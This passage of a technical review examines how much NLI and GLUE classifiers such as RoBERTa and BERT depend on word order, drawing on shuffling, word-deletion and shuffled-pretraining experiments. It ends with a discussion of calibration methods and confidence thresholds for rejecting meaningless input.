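Models trained only on MNLI did poorly on all three rounds of ANLI even when the words were in normal order. RoBERTa-large's accuracy was 45.6% on the first round, 27.1% on the second and 26.8% on the third. Its $\Omega_{\max}$ was about 90% on all three, which Sinha and colleagues describe as a drastic improvement in generalization. But $P^c$ was between 39% and 48%, and $P^f$ was about 30%. By the same calculation as before, the average accuracy on shuffled ANLI pairs was between 30% and 35%, about the same as guessing.

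On the second and third rounds, shuffling raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy, but only from below chance to about chance. Shuffling probably removed some of what the annotators had put in to mislead models.

The results for Chinese resemble those for MNLI. Sinha and colleagues trained a Chinese RoBERTa-large on OCNLI, a Chinese NLI dataset, where its accuracy was 78.4%. Its $\Omega_{\max}$ was 98.8%, its $P^c$ 72.6% and its $P^f$ 33.9%. The effect is therefore not limited to English or to the way English models split words into tokens.

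### Which word orders keep the correct label

Models label some of the 100 versions of a pair differently from others, which would not happen if they only counted words. Sinha and colleagues therefore looked for what distinguishes the versions that a model labels correctly.

They first checked how many pairs of neighboring words had survived the shuffle, using BLEU-2, a measure of word-pair overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Versions that kept more neighbors together were more likely to get the correct label. When they glued 25%, 50% or 75% of a sentence's words together before shuffling, the share of correct labels rose steadily with the amount of preserved order. But the transformers still correctly labeled 66% of the versions with the lowest overlap (a BLEU-2 between 0 and 0.15), so intact word pairs explain only a small part of the effect.

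Next they considered parts of speech, such as noun and verb. A word like "river" tends to have certain parts of speech nearby, whichever words those happen to be. Sinha and colleagues found the $k$ most common parts of speech around each word in the training data, $T_k(w)$, and around the same word in a given sentence $S$, $N_k(w, S)$. The word's score is the share that the two lists have in common:

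$$\beta_k(w, S) = \frac{1}{k}\,\big|\,T_k(w) \cap N_k(w, S)\,\big|$$

If three out of four match, the score is 0.75. They averaged the scores over each sentence, then divided the shuffled version's average by the original's. A ratio near 1 means the shuffled words have neighbors about as typical as before.

As this ratio rose, the three transformers output the correct label more often, while the older networks' share of correct labels stayed the same or fell. Sinha and colleagues suggest that transformers partly reconstruct the original sentence from what they have learned about each word's usual neighbors.

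The results support this only in part. They show that the transformers use more than word counts, since a word's neighbors would not affect a model that only counted words. But a version with typical neighbors also looks more like ordinary text, so a transformer may process it more normally without reconstructing anything. The 66% on versions with hardly any intact pairs suggests that the predictions depend mostly on the words themselves, while arrangement accounts for much of the variation between versions. The older networks, whose $P^c$ is higher and whose labels do not follow the parts of speech, behave more like word counters.

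A model can extract much of a scrambled text's meaning without restoring its exact order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested whether recent language models could put scrambled characters back in order. When the text was a subject and a predicate, the models often recovered its meaning but not the exact sequence. Verb-object combinations were harder, and the models' guesses were plausible but in the wrong order.

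### Two experts and 200 shuffled pairs

Sinha and colleagues also asked two NLI experts, one of them a linguist, to label 200 shuffled MNLI pairs. RoBERTa-large had labeled half of the original pairs correctly and half wrongly. One expert labeled 58.1% correctly and the other 37.8%, with margins of error between six and seven points. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the experts did much worse than RoBERTa.

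The comparison is biased, because they had selected only shuffled versions that RoBERTa-large labeled correctly. Its score on these 200 pairs is 100% by construction. A fairer comparison is with its average on all versions, taken from $P^c$ and $P^f$:

| | Original labeled correctly by RoBERTa-large | Original labeled wrongly | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 64.9% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
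| Second expert | 41.1% | 34.9% | 37.8% |
| RoBERTa-large, versions shown to experts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-large, average version | 70.7% | 38.3% | 54.5% |

By this standard, the first expert did about as well as RoBERTa-large. The comparison is still imperfect because whatever made the selected versions easy for RoBERTa-large may have made them easier for people too. A proper test would give people and the model the same randomly chosen versions.

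The second expert did little better than guessing, as did the untrained crowd workers of Gupta and colleagues, who got 35% right. With only two experts, the 20-point gap between them could reflect ability, patience or a different approach to the task. But the first expert's score is hard to reconcile with the claim that shuffled pairs contain no information about the correct label. Both experts did somewhat better on the pairs that RoBERTa-large had originally labeled correctly. Sinha and colleagues think that word overlap gave the experts hints about the label, as it does for models.

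### Other tasks and the words and layers that matter

How much shuffling words affects a model's answers depends heavily on the task it has learned. Pham and colleagues compared six tasks with two labels each, using classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They used only examples that a classifier had labeled correctly in normal order, with equal numbers of each label, and shuffled only one sentence per example. The table shows the share of labels that stayed correct when they shuffled single words, shuffled groups of three words, or swapped two nouns.

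| Task | Question for the classifier | Words shuffled | Groups of three shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| RTE | Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 83.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9% | 89.4% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 84.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
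| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

The 50.7% on CoLA is a sign of success, because the classifiers called almost every shuffled sentence ungrammatical, which disagrees with the original label for half of the examples. So these models can detect scrambled text if the task rewards it. On the other five tasks, their predictions mostly stayed the same, and shuffling lowered their average confidence by only about two percentage points.

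Swapping two nouns is in some ways a harder test because it usually keeps the sentence grammatical. RoBERTa was 99% confident that a sentence about Phillips managing Apollo answered the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" But for film reviews, the label often should stay the same, since swapping two nouns rarely turns praise into criticism.

In the reviews, one word often decided the label. Pham and colleagues estimated each word's importance with LIME, a method that hides words and measures how the confidence changes. They did this for reviews that RoBERTa had labeled correctly in five different random orders, then looked up each review's most important word in a dictionary of positive and negative words. The dictionary contained 57% of these words. When the word was positive, the review was always positive, and when it was negative, the review was negative 94% of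 the time. Shuffling also barely changed the importance of individual words on four of the six tasks, though importance became noticeably less stable on CoLA and RTE. They measured this on examples whose labels had stayed the same in all five shuffles, where one would expect importance to be most stable.

For tasks with two texts, they looked for attention heads that match words across the texts. RoBERTa-base has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and each head determines how strongly the model connects each token to the others. On QNLI, 15 of the heads gave their highest weights to similar words in the question and the answer, such as "manage" and "managed", wherever they stood in the question. In about 92% of the cases, the head that matched words most strongly was in the first three layers.

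Pham and colleagues then switched off these 15 heads. Accuracy fell from 100% to 75.5% on examples the model had previously labeled correctly, compared with 97.0% when they switched off 15 random heads. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about half its advantage over chance. This is more direct evidence than a correlation that the model relies on word matching. The same three heads did most of the matching on QNLI, QQP, RTE and MRPC, probably because all four classifiers started from the same pretrained RoBERTa. Pham and colleagues did not run this analysis on MNLI or SNLI.

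They shuffled ANLI pairs and tested a RoBERTa-base model trained on ANLI, SNLI, MNLI and a fact-checking dataset. The model kept 57.7% of its correct labels when they shuffled single words and 69.0% when they shuffled groups of three words. Allowing for its three labels, ANLI is therefore more sensitive to word order than the other tasks except CoLA.

Finally, before fine-tuning RoBERTa on each task, they trained it to distinguish real sentences from sentences with two words swapped. The resulting classifiers were roughly one and a half to two times as sensitive to shuffling. Average accuracy on RTE rose from 72.2% to 73.2%, but on the other four tasks it changed by less than 0.3 points. Greater sensitivity to word order seems to add little to accuracy on these tasks.

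### Preserved order among neighbors

Even a complete shuffle of the words leaves their spelling intact. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, argue that this explains why earlier studies found so little sensitivity to order. They separated two kinds of damage. Local damage breaks up neighboring characters, and they measured how well a text avoids it with chrF-2, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap in pairs of adjacent characters. Global damage moves characters far from where they started. For a text of $k$ characters, they measured it as

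$$\text{IDC} = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big|\,p'(j) - p(j)\,\big|$$

where $p(j)$ and $p'(j)$ are the positions of character $j$ before and after. An IDC of 0.3 means that the average character moved by 30% of the length of the text.

Shuffling "The scholar is typesetting." into "scholar typesetting is The." gives an IDC of 0.29 but leaves chrF-2 at 0.92. Swapping neighboring characters can turn the same sentence into "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig.", which moves the average character by only 4% of the sentence's length but lowers chrF-2 to 0.32. Clouâtre and colleagues tested about 50 such changes, at the level of words, parts of words and characters, on the GLUE tasks. Performance followed chrF-2 closely for almost every model and depended much less on how far characters moved.

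Models that read single characters showed nearly the same pattern, so it cannot be caused mainly by misspelled words breaking into tokens that a model does not recognize. *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022) adds that character-based tests also suit languages without spaces between words, to which many of the earlier shuffling tests do not apply.

"Local" here mostly means the order of letters within words. The results therefore indicate that models need to recognize the words, and Clouâtre and colleagues conclude that knowing which words are present is enough for much of GLUE. The experiments with glued words and groups of three show that the order of neighboring words also matters, but less. People also seem to tolerate reordering better when it is local. Both Clouâtre and colleagues and Pham and colleagues cite research in which people coped with scrambled sentences,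 or responded to them as strongly as to normal ones, if words that belong together stayed close.

Pretraining affects how much a transformer uses word order. Clouâtre and colleagues trained transformers with and without position embeddings, which tell the model where each token stands. Without pretraining, removing the embeddings changed the GLUE score by only about two points in either direction, so the model relied almost entirely on which words appeared, regardless of their order. With pretraining, position information improved performance considerably. Yet pretrained models can also do without word order when the words alone provide enough information. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, a version of OLMo-3.1-32B that had only been pretrained extracted answers from reasoning with shuffled words about as accurately as the version trained to follow instructions.

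## Training on shuffled or incomplete text

In the experiments so far, classifiers were trained on ordinary sentences and tested on damaged ones. Several groups also did the reverse, training on damaged text and testing on ordinary sentences. If a classifier still scores well, it did not need to learn from the missing information to do well on that benchmark, so the result is evidence about the dataset more than about the classifier.

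### Fine-tuning on shuffled pairs

Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words in the premise and hypothesis of every MNLI training pair once, kept the labels, and fine-tuned three models on the shuffled pairs. They used the same settings and number of pairs as in normal training. The table gives accuracy on unshuffled test pairs, first after normal training and then after training on shuffled pairs.

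| Test set | RoBERTa-large | BART-large | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.6% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 86.2% | 80.0% → 76.0% |
| SNLI | 88.3% → 87.3% | 88.8% → 85.9% | 73.8% → 71.9% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 45.6% → 36.7% | 45.5% → 33.6% | 25.1% → 25.0% |

RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI fell by only 2.9 points, but its error rate rose by almost a third, from 9.4% to 12.3%. On the first round of ANLI, its accuracy fell from 12 points above chance to 3. It scored below chance on the second and third rounds after either kind of training, so those rounds provide no evidence about word order. None of the models were trained on ANLI, so the first round shows only how much of what they learned from MNLI carried over.

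Gupta and colleagues applied their Shuffle rule to the training sets of all five of their tasks, again using RoBERTa-base.

| Dataset | Normal training | Shuffled training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.31% | 84.56% | −2.75 |
| SNLI | 90.87% | 89.44% | −1.43 |
| QQP | 90.70% | 92.15% | +1.45 |
| MRPC | 89.46% | 84.80% | −4.66 |
| SST-2 | 94.04% | 91.97% | −2.07 |

The gain on QQP is probably an error. The paper lists the results of normal training twice, and the lists differ for SNLI and QQP. The list used for comparison with shuffled training has 90.70% for SNLI and 94.04% for QQP, but the other list has those figures for QQP and SST-2. Someone may have copied them into the wrong columns. The table above uses the other list, but the QQP row is unreliable whichever list is used.

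Gupta and colleagues conclude that their models do not use the right kind of evidence for their predictions. This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because a classifier trained on shuffled text has no word order to learn from, while one trained on normal text may have learned to use it.

RoBERTa could still have used word order to label the test sentences, because they were in normal order and it had read ordinary text in pretraining. The experiment therefore does not quite show that the benchmark can be solved without word order. A stricter test removes the same information from both the training and the test pairs.

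### Deleting whole classes of words

In *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues ran this stricter test by deleting words. They used a program to tag every word in MNLI by part of speech, then deleted all words of one class from both sentences, leaving the rest in order. Without nouns, one pair becomes "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a". BERT correctly labeled it a contradiction, as a reader might too, since "not all" conflicts with "every single". Other remnants, such as "The are a better", give a reader much less information. Nobody tested how well people could label these pairs.

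For each class of words, they fine-tuned and tested BERT-base in three ways, with the words removed from only the training pairs, only the test pairs, or both. The last two rows below show the results of keeping only certain classes.

| Deleted words | Missing in training | Missing in test | Missing in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Conjunctions | 83.1% | 82.8% | 83.1% |
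| Pronouns | 83.3% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| Determiners | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Numbers | 82.4% | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| Adjectives | 81.7% | 74.6% | 76.4% |
| Verbs | 81.4% | 74.0% | 76.3% |
| Adverbs | 80.2% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Nouns | 80.7% | 69.8% | 73.4% |
| All but nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 79.8% | 71.8% | 76.3% |
| All but nouns and verbs | 71.1% | 52.9% | 61.3% |

Comparing the last two columns helps to separate the benchmark from the model. Let $A(s,t)$ be the accuracy after training on text $s$ and testing on text $t$, where $n$ stands for normal text and $d$ for text with deletions. The loss from deleting words only in the test pairs then has two parts:

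$$A(n,n) - A(n,d) = \big[A(n,n) - A(d,d)\big] + \big[A(d,d) - A(n,d)\big]$$

The first bracket is the accuracy that BERT loses even after training on incomplete text, which roughly measures how much the benchmark requires the deleted words. The second bracket is the accuracy that this training recovers. It can be large because the normal classifier relied on the deleted words when other cues would have been enough, or because the incomplete text was too different from its training data.

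BERT lost 13.9 points when nouns were missing only from the test pairs, and training it without nouns recovered 3.6 of those points. When only nouns and verbs remained in the test pairs, it lost 30.8 points, and training on text cut in the same way recovered 8.4. The partial recovery shows that BERT had relied on some of the deleted words more than MNLI required, or at least performed worse without them when it had not been trained that way. Most of the loss remained after retraining, which suggests that the deleted words mattered to the task itself.

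Deleting adverbs from the training pairs lowered accuracy more than deleting any other single word class, although MNLI contains about 4.5 times as many nouns, so the number of deleted words alone does not explain the losses. Tagging programs usually count "not" and "never" as adverbs, which may explain this result. These words are strongly associated with the contradiction label in MNLI, but they also change what a sentence means, so the loss does not show whether BERT had learned the association or the meaning. Accuracy did not clearly track the amount of word overlap left between premise and hypothesis either. Training on normal pairs together with all the single-class deletions slightly raised accuracy on normal pairs, from 83.7% to 84.1%.

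### The contrast with ANLI and other tasks

ANLI suffered far more from missing nouns. Talman and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, trained on ANLI together with SNLI, MNLI and a fact-checking dataset.

| ANLI round | Normal | No nouns in training | No nouns in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73.8% | 57.6% | 43.7% |
| Second | 48.9% | 40.3% | 36.0% |
| Third | 44.4% | 41.0% | 32.4% |

Talman and colleagues take the larger losses on ANLI as evidence that it contains fewer artifacts and is a better benchmark. The difference in models does not explain the contrast, since RoBERTa-base later behaved much like BERT on MNLI, but the content of the datasets might. ANLI's premises are longer, and by the paper's counts, deleting nouns removed about 28 words per test pair in the first round, compared with about 8 in MNLI. Deleting numbers lowered accuracy by 15.1 points in the first round but only 2.0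 on MNLI, and the ANLI pairs contained about eight times as many numbers. Some of ANLI's sensitivity may therefore reflect what its texts are about. Talman and colleagues also did not report results with nouns removed from both training and test data, which would have shown most directly how much ANLI requires nouns.

Deleting conjunctions, pronouns or determiners from the test pairs raised accuracy on the second and third rounds by at most 2.1 points. Talman and colleagues suggest that the deletions made the essential content of long premises easier to pick out. Each round has only 1,000 to 1,200 test pairs, so gains this small could also be due to chance.

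In a second study, *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) extended the deletions to eight GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-base. On film reviews, accuracy was 94.6% on normal text and 88.8% when nouns were removed from both the training and test data. On QNLI, the question-and-answer task, the classifier trained on normal text lost 21.6 points when tested on text without nouns. Training without nouns reduced this loss to 10.6 points. The classifier trained on normal text had evidently come to depend on nouns much more than the benchmark required, or was especially disrupted by their absence.

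The clearest contrast is with CoLA, the grammaticality task. Its score measures correlation with the correct labels, where 0 means no correlation and 100 means a perfect match. RoBERTa scored 64.1 on normal text, 23.3 after training without verbs, and 4.3 when verbs were removed only from the test sentences. But removing the verb from a grammatical sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, so the original label is often wrong. The 4.3 may therefore mean that the classifier correctly labeled the verbless sentences ungrammatical. Training on verbless sentences labeled "grammatical" also teaches a classifier the wrong rule.

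The drop in accuracy on RTE should also be interpreted cautiously. Removing nouns from the training data lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 47.3%, and the score was exactly the same whether or not the test pairs contained nouns. This suggests that the classifier gave every pair the same label. RTE is a small dataset, so training may have failed.

Talman and colleagues also looked for clues that the classifiers could still use. A dictionary of positive and negative words was enough to identify the correct sentiment in 383 of the 761 noun-free reviews that RoBERTa had labeled correctly. In the paraphrase task MRPC, 76% of the correctly labeled pairs without nouns still contained a matching synonym or other one-word paraphrase. Talman and colleagues did not report the share among incorrectly labeled pairs, so it is hard to say how much these matches helped.

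RoBERTa may also partly fill in the missing words, since it was pretrained to predict hidden words. With one noun hidden in each MRPC sentence, it predicted the noun correctly 34.1% of the time, and 14.7% of the time when all the other nouns were missing too. For verbs, the figures were 66.4% and 31.1%. Prediction is probably harder in the main experiment, where nothing marks the gaps.

### Pretraining on shuffled text

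All of these classifiers started from language models pretrained on ordinary text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the pretraining text as well. They trained RoBERTa-base from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, with the words of each sentence in random order. In other versions, they kept stretches of two, three or four words together. They then fine-tuned every model on normal text.

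One comparison model was pretrained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which destroys the information about which words occur together. Another was pretrained on normal sentences but had no position embeddings, so it had no information about where each word appeared. A third had random weights and no pretraining. The results below include PAWS, a paraphrase test built from sentence pairs with nearly the same words, often in a different order.

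| Pretraining | MNLI | RTE | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1% | 73.6% | 94.5% |
| Shuffled, stretches of four words intact | 83.8% | 70.9% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled word by word | 82.6% | 68.5% | 89.7% |
| Words drawn at random | 71.9% | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Normal text, no position embeddings | 63.4% | 54.8% | 57.2% |
| None | 65.7% | 53.0% | 56.6% |

Pretraining on shuffled text raised MNLI accuracy by 16.9 points over random weights, about 83% of the 20.4-point gain from normal text. Across the tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points. Sinha, Jia and colleagues conclude that pretraining succeeds mostly because models learn which words occur together, and much less because they learn grammar.

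The tasks might not need word order, or the models might learn the order they need during fine-tuning. A further experiment tested these explanations by shuffling the fine-tuning text as well and evaluating the models on normal text. Accuracy dropped only slightly on QQP and QNLI. It fell noticeably on every other task, most of all on CoLA, RTE and PAWS, though it could stay above 80% on MNLI, SST-2 and MRPC. Both explanations are therefore partly right. Even models that had never read a normal sentence in pretraining learned to use word order when the fine-tuning text contained it.

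The model without position embeddings scored 19 points lower on MNLI than the model trained on shuffled sentences, although neither could learn normal word order directly. One difference is that shuffling kept each sentence's words together, while the model without position embeddings processed several sentences as one unordered collection. Sinha, Jia and colleagues tested whether this mattered by training a model on text with words shuffled across the whole stretch that a model reads at once. It did worse than the model trained on shuffled sentences, but clearly better than the one without position embeddings.

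### How word order survives the shuffling

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) argue that the shuffled training text still contained information about order. Much of this information remained because Sinha, Jia and colleagues shuffled the words before RoBERTa split the rarer ones into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed next to each other in the right order. A model with position embeddings can learn from these pieces that neighboring positions belong together, and can apply this to neighboring words when it later reads normal text.

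Short sentences also keep some of their word order when shuffled. If every word must move, "dogs chase cats" can only become "chase cats dogs" or "cats dogs chase", and each version keeps one pair of adjacent words from the original.

A weaker clue remains even when the pieces of words are shuffled too. Some words occur mostly in short sentences, like "thank" in "thank you", so they tend to be near the beginning or end of a sentence however it is shuffled. To test whether this clue is enough, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on randomly drawn words. The position embeddings showed a pattern when short and long sentences had different word frequencies, but not when all sentences had the same ones.

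Ravishankar and colleagues also tried to read word order from the internal representations of the full-size models. Given two words from a normal sentence, a simple classifier had to decide which came first. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80.4% of the time for the model trained on normal text, 71.8% for the one trained on shuffled text and 50.2% for the one without position embeddings. The researchers conclude that the model trained on shuffled text contains substantial information about natural word order. But the test sentences were in normal order, so the result may show only that the model preserves the positions of the words it receives.

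These clues are a good explanation for why position embeddings help even on shuffled text, but we don't know how much of the 82.6% on MNLI depends on the clues. Measuring this would require a full-size model pretrained on text shuffled after splitting. Ravishankar and colleagues trained only small models on such text, and those were too weak to fine-tune for these tasks.

### Tasks that reveal the damage

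Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the full-size models on tasks harder than those in GLUE. In WinoGrande and the Winograd schemas (WSC), the model must work out what a pronoun or a gap refers to. For example, in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", swapping the two names changes who "he" is without changing which words the sentence contains.

| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled word by word | No position embeddings |
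|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| MultiRC (questions on a passage) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 |
| WiC (senses of a word) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ReCoRD (gaps in news texts) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| WSC | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

The scores are accuracies, except on MultiRC and ReCoRD, which use F1 scores that give credit for partly correct answers. Guessing gives about 50% on WinoGrande, so shuffled pretraining removed more than half of the model's lead over chance. Fine-tuning on normal text did not make up for this loss. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were filtered to remove examples that a model could solve with superficial cues, which supports the view that the small losses on GLUE partly reflect weaknesses in its datasets.

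Ravishankar and colleagues count COPA and MultiRC among the tasks on which scores barely drop. For MultiRC, this depends on the measure. The exact match score, which requires every answer to a question to be correct, fell from 21.9 to 15.0, almost a third.

Training on shuffled text also greatly lowered scores in a grammar test that Sinha, Jia and colleagues ran without fine-tuning. Each model had to give the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in sentences with another noun between subject and verb. The model trained on normal text chose correctly in 91.2% of cases and the one trained on shuffled text in 59.0%, where guessing gives 50%. On a second set of sentences, they scored 88.1% and 70.7%. On a third set, they scored almost the same, but the model trained on normal text reached only 68.7%.

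Tests that train an extra classifier on the model's representations can hide such damage. A classifier trained to identify the dependencies between words in a sentence scored 80.4% with the normal model and 69.3% with the one trained on shuffled text. It scored 74.2% with the model pretrained on randomly drawn words. That model cannot have learned any grammar, so the classifier had evidently learned much of the task itself.

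Shuffled pretraining also does little harm on some other tasks. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) retested the models on word analogies and found that shuffling raised or lowered their scores only slightly, while removing position embeddings lowered them a lot.

### What a benchmark requires and what a model has learned

A classifier trained on shuffled pairs scored 87.7% on MNLI, so a score in that range is not evidence that a model learned to use word order in fine-tuning. But a classifier trained on normal pairs clearly responds to word order, and more than it needs to for a high MNLI score. Shuffling the training pairs lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on normal MNLI by about 3 points, while shuffling the test pairs lowered the normally trained model's accuracy by about 23, though some of the larger drop may come from unfamiliar input. Srikanth and Rudinger likewise found, by editing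 premises, that RoBERTa uses the premise even when the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the label.

Pretraining on normal text also leads a model to encode whether words are out of order. Sinha, Jia and colleagues tested how well a small classifier could tell, from a model's representation of a sentence, whether two neighboring words had been swapped. It was right 81.8% of the time with the model they pretrained on normal text, but only 58.4% with the one pretrained on shuffled text. They also found that the normal model sometimes did worse than the shuffled one when they fine-tuned both on shuffled text and tested them on normal text. They attribute this to the normal model representing the two kinds of text very differently, so that what it learns from one carries over poorly to the other.

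MNLI has no label for jumbled text, and training on shuffled text lowers accuracy there by only a few points, so fine-tuning does little to make a classifier's output depend on word order. The encoder may still represent the jumbling in a pair that the classifier labels confidently.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues suggest two explanations for their results. The benchmarks may be too easy, or people may depend on word order less than linguists assume, because knowledge of the world often settles who did what to whom. Malkin and colleagues' *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* supports the second explanation by showing that a language model could often restore the order of typical English sentences from the words alone. But this method finds only the most likely sentence, and Sinha, Jia and colleagues point out that grammar concerns what a sentence actually says, which may be something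 unlikely, such as a man biting a dog.

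## Recalibrating classifiers and training them to reject meaningless input

Ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI doesn't train a classifier to be less confident on jumbled text. Some researchers have tried to correct classifiers' confidence in general, hoping it would also fall on invalid inputs. Others have added invalid inputs to the training data, labeled with the output they want. Training on invalid inputs works very well for the kinds of damage included in the training data and unevenly for other kinds. General recalibration seems to achieve little, although the best-known test of it used a measure that could hardly have detected an effect.

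### Three recalibration methods

Label smoothing changes the training targets. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the correct label $y$ and 0 for the others. Label smoothing mixes this target with equal probabilities for all $K$ labels:

$$t_c = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[c = y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Gupta and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$. With three labels, the target probability is 93.3% for the correct label and 3.3% for each of the others, so training penalizes a classifier for being 99% confident even when it is right.

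Focal loss changes how much each training pair counts. If $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label, the loss is

$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the value they chose, a pair contributes only 1% of its ordinary loss when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, so training does little to raise that probability further.

Temperature scaling leaves training as it is and divides the finished classifier's scores by a number $T$ before the softmax:

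$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. Gupta and colleagues fitted it on held-out pairs and obtained 3.21.

The table shows how the methods affected RoBERTa-base on MNLI. The last three columns give the share of invalid inputs on which the model kept its label.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Sort, Reverse, Shuffle, CopySort | Gradient-guided rules | PBSMT |
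|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 0.11 | 82.4% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Label smoothing | 86.9% | 0.06 | 81.9% | 59.5% | 56.3% |
| Focal loss | 87.0% | 0.05 | 80.4% | 60.3% | 56.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 87.3% | 0.09 | 81.5% | 59.2% | 57.0% |

All three methods reduced the calibration error, but none lowered agreement by more than two points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that calibration does not improve a model's response to invalid inputs.

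### What agreement cannot measure

Temperature scaling could not have changed agreement, which depends only on the predicted labels. It divides all the scores by the same positive number, so the highest score stays highest and the label stays the same.

The small differences in the table must have other causes. The baseline figures for Sort, Reverse, Shuffle and CopySort average 81.5%, the same as the figure after temperature scaling, so the 82.4% is probably a calculation error. The gradient-guided rules may have picked slightly different tokens, because the gradient depends on the temperature.

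Temperature scaling does change confidence. Suppose the classifier gives one label 95% and each of the others 2.5%, so that the top label is 38 times as probable as either of them. Dividing the scores by 3.21 reduces this ratio to $38^{1/3.21} \approx 3.1$, and the confidence becomes

$$\frac{3.1}{3.1 + 1 + 1} \approx 61\%$$

RoBERTa's average confidence on invalid MNLI inputs is about 95%, so this is a large improvement by Gupta and colleagues' standard of a confidence near one third. But the same correction reduces a confidence of 98.3%, the average on valid pairs, to 69%. A program that uses the classifier still has no good way to tell the two kinds of input apart.

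Temperature scaling can also make a model underconfident. On the film reviews of SST-2, it raised RoBERTa's ECE from 0.05 to 0.24. RoBERTa was wrong on about 6% of these reviews, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the error rate, so at least 0.18 of the 0.24 must come from underconfidence.

Label smoothing and focal loss change the training, so they can change the labels a classifier predicts, but they are also meant to adjust confidence. Gupta and colleagues do not report how confident the recalibrated classifiers were on invalid inputs, so their experiment does not show whether recalibration lowers that confidence. Feng and colleagues give a better reason to expect little from temperature scaling. It matches confidence to accuracy over a whole set of predictions, so it does not correct the classifier on particular inputs such as one-word hypotheses.

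### Confidence thresholds

The simplest way to let a classifier abstain is to return its label only when its confidence reaches a threshold $\theta$. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), this "reject option" goes back to Chow, who in 1970 weighed the loss from an error against that from a refusal.

Gupta and colleagues applied a confidence threshold after temperature scaling. They tried values from one third to 1 in steps of 0.001 and chose the one that caught the most invalid inputs while lowering accuracy on valid held-out pairs by no more than 3%. On MNLI, it caught 58.0% of invalid inputs, while accuracy on valid pairs fell from 87.3% to 83.4%. On the paraphrase dataset QQP, it caught only 29.2%.

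The drop in accuracy understates how many valid pairs the program refused, because refusing a pair that the classifier would have mislabeled doesn't lower accuracy. The program must have refused between 3.9% and 16.6% of valid pairs. The share is 3.9% if the classifier would have labeled every refused pair correctly, and 16.6% if the program also refused every pair the classifier would have mislabeled.

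A threshold can only work if confidence is usually lower on invalid inputs than on valid ones. Average confidence is lower, but the difference is small and depends on the rule used to alter the input. Before temperature scaling, RoBERTa's average confidence was 98.3% on valid pairs, 98.0% on inputs altered by CopySort and 90.5% on those altered by Repeat.

Temperature scaling hardly helps a confidence threshold reject meaningless input, because the threshold depends on how the inputs rank by confidence. With two labels, temperature scaling preserves the ranking exactly. With three, two inputs can swap places only if the remaining probability is split differently between the other labels. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that calibration and ranking are separate properties. A classifier can be badly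 calibrated and still rank its correct predictions above its mistakes.

They also found that label smoothing can improve calibration but damage the ranking. They trained image classifiers with different amounts of smoothing, then accepted only the most confident predictions. To keep errors among the accepted images at 1%, the classifiers trained with label smoothing had to reject almost every image. They attribute this to label smoothing suppressing the highest score more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, which brings correct and incorrect predictions closer together. Their main tests used images and ordinary mistakes, so the finding may not carry over to invalid text, but it does show that a lower ECE doesn't guarantee a better threshold.

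Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is more fundamental than poorly calibrated confidence. Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source than the training data. A classifier's confidence reflects how strongly it favors one label over the others, but detecting these inputs requires determining whether any of the labels should apply. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs can confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has features that separate the two.

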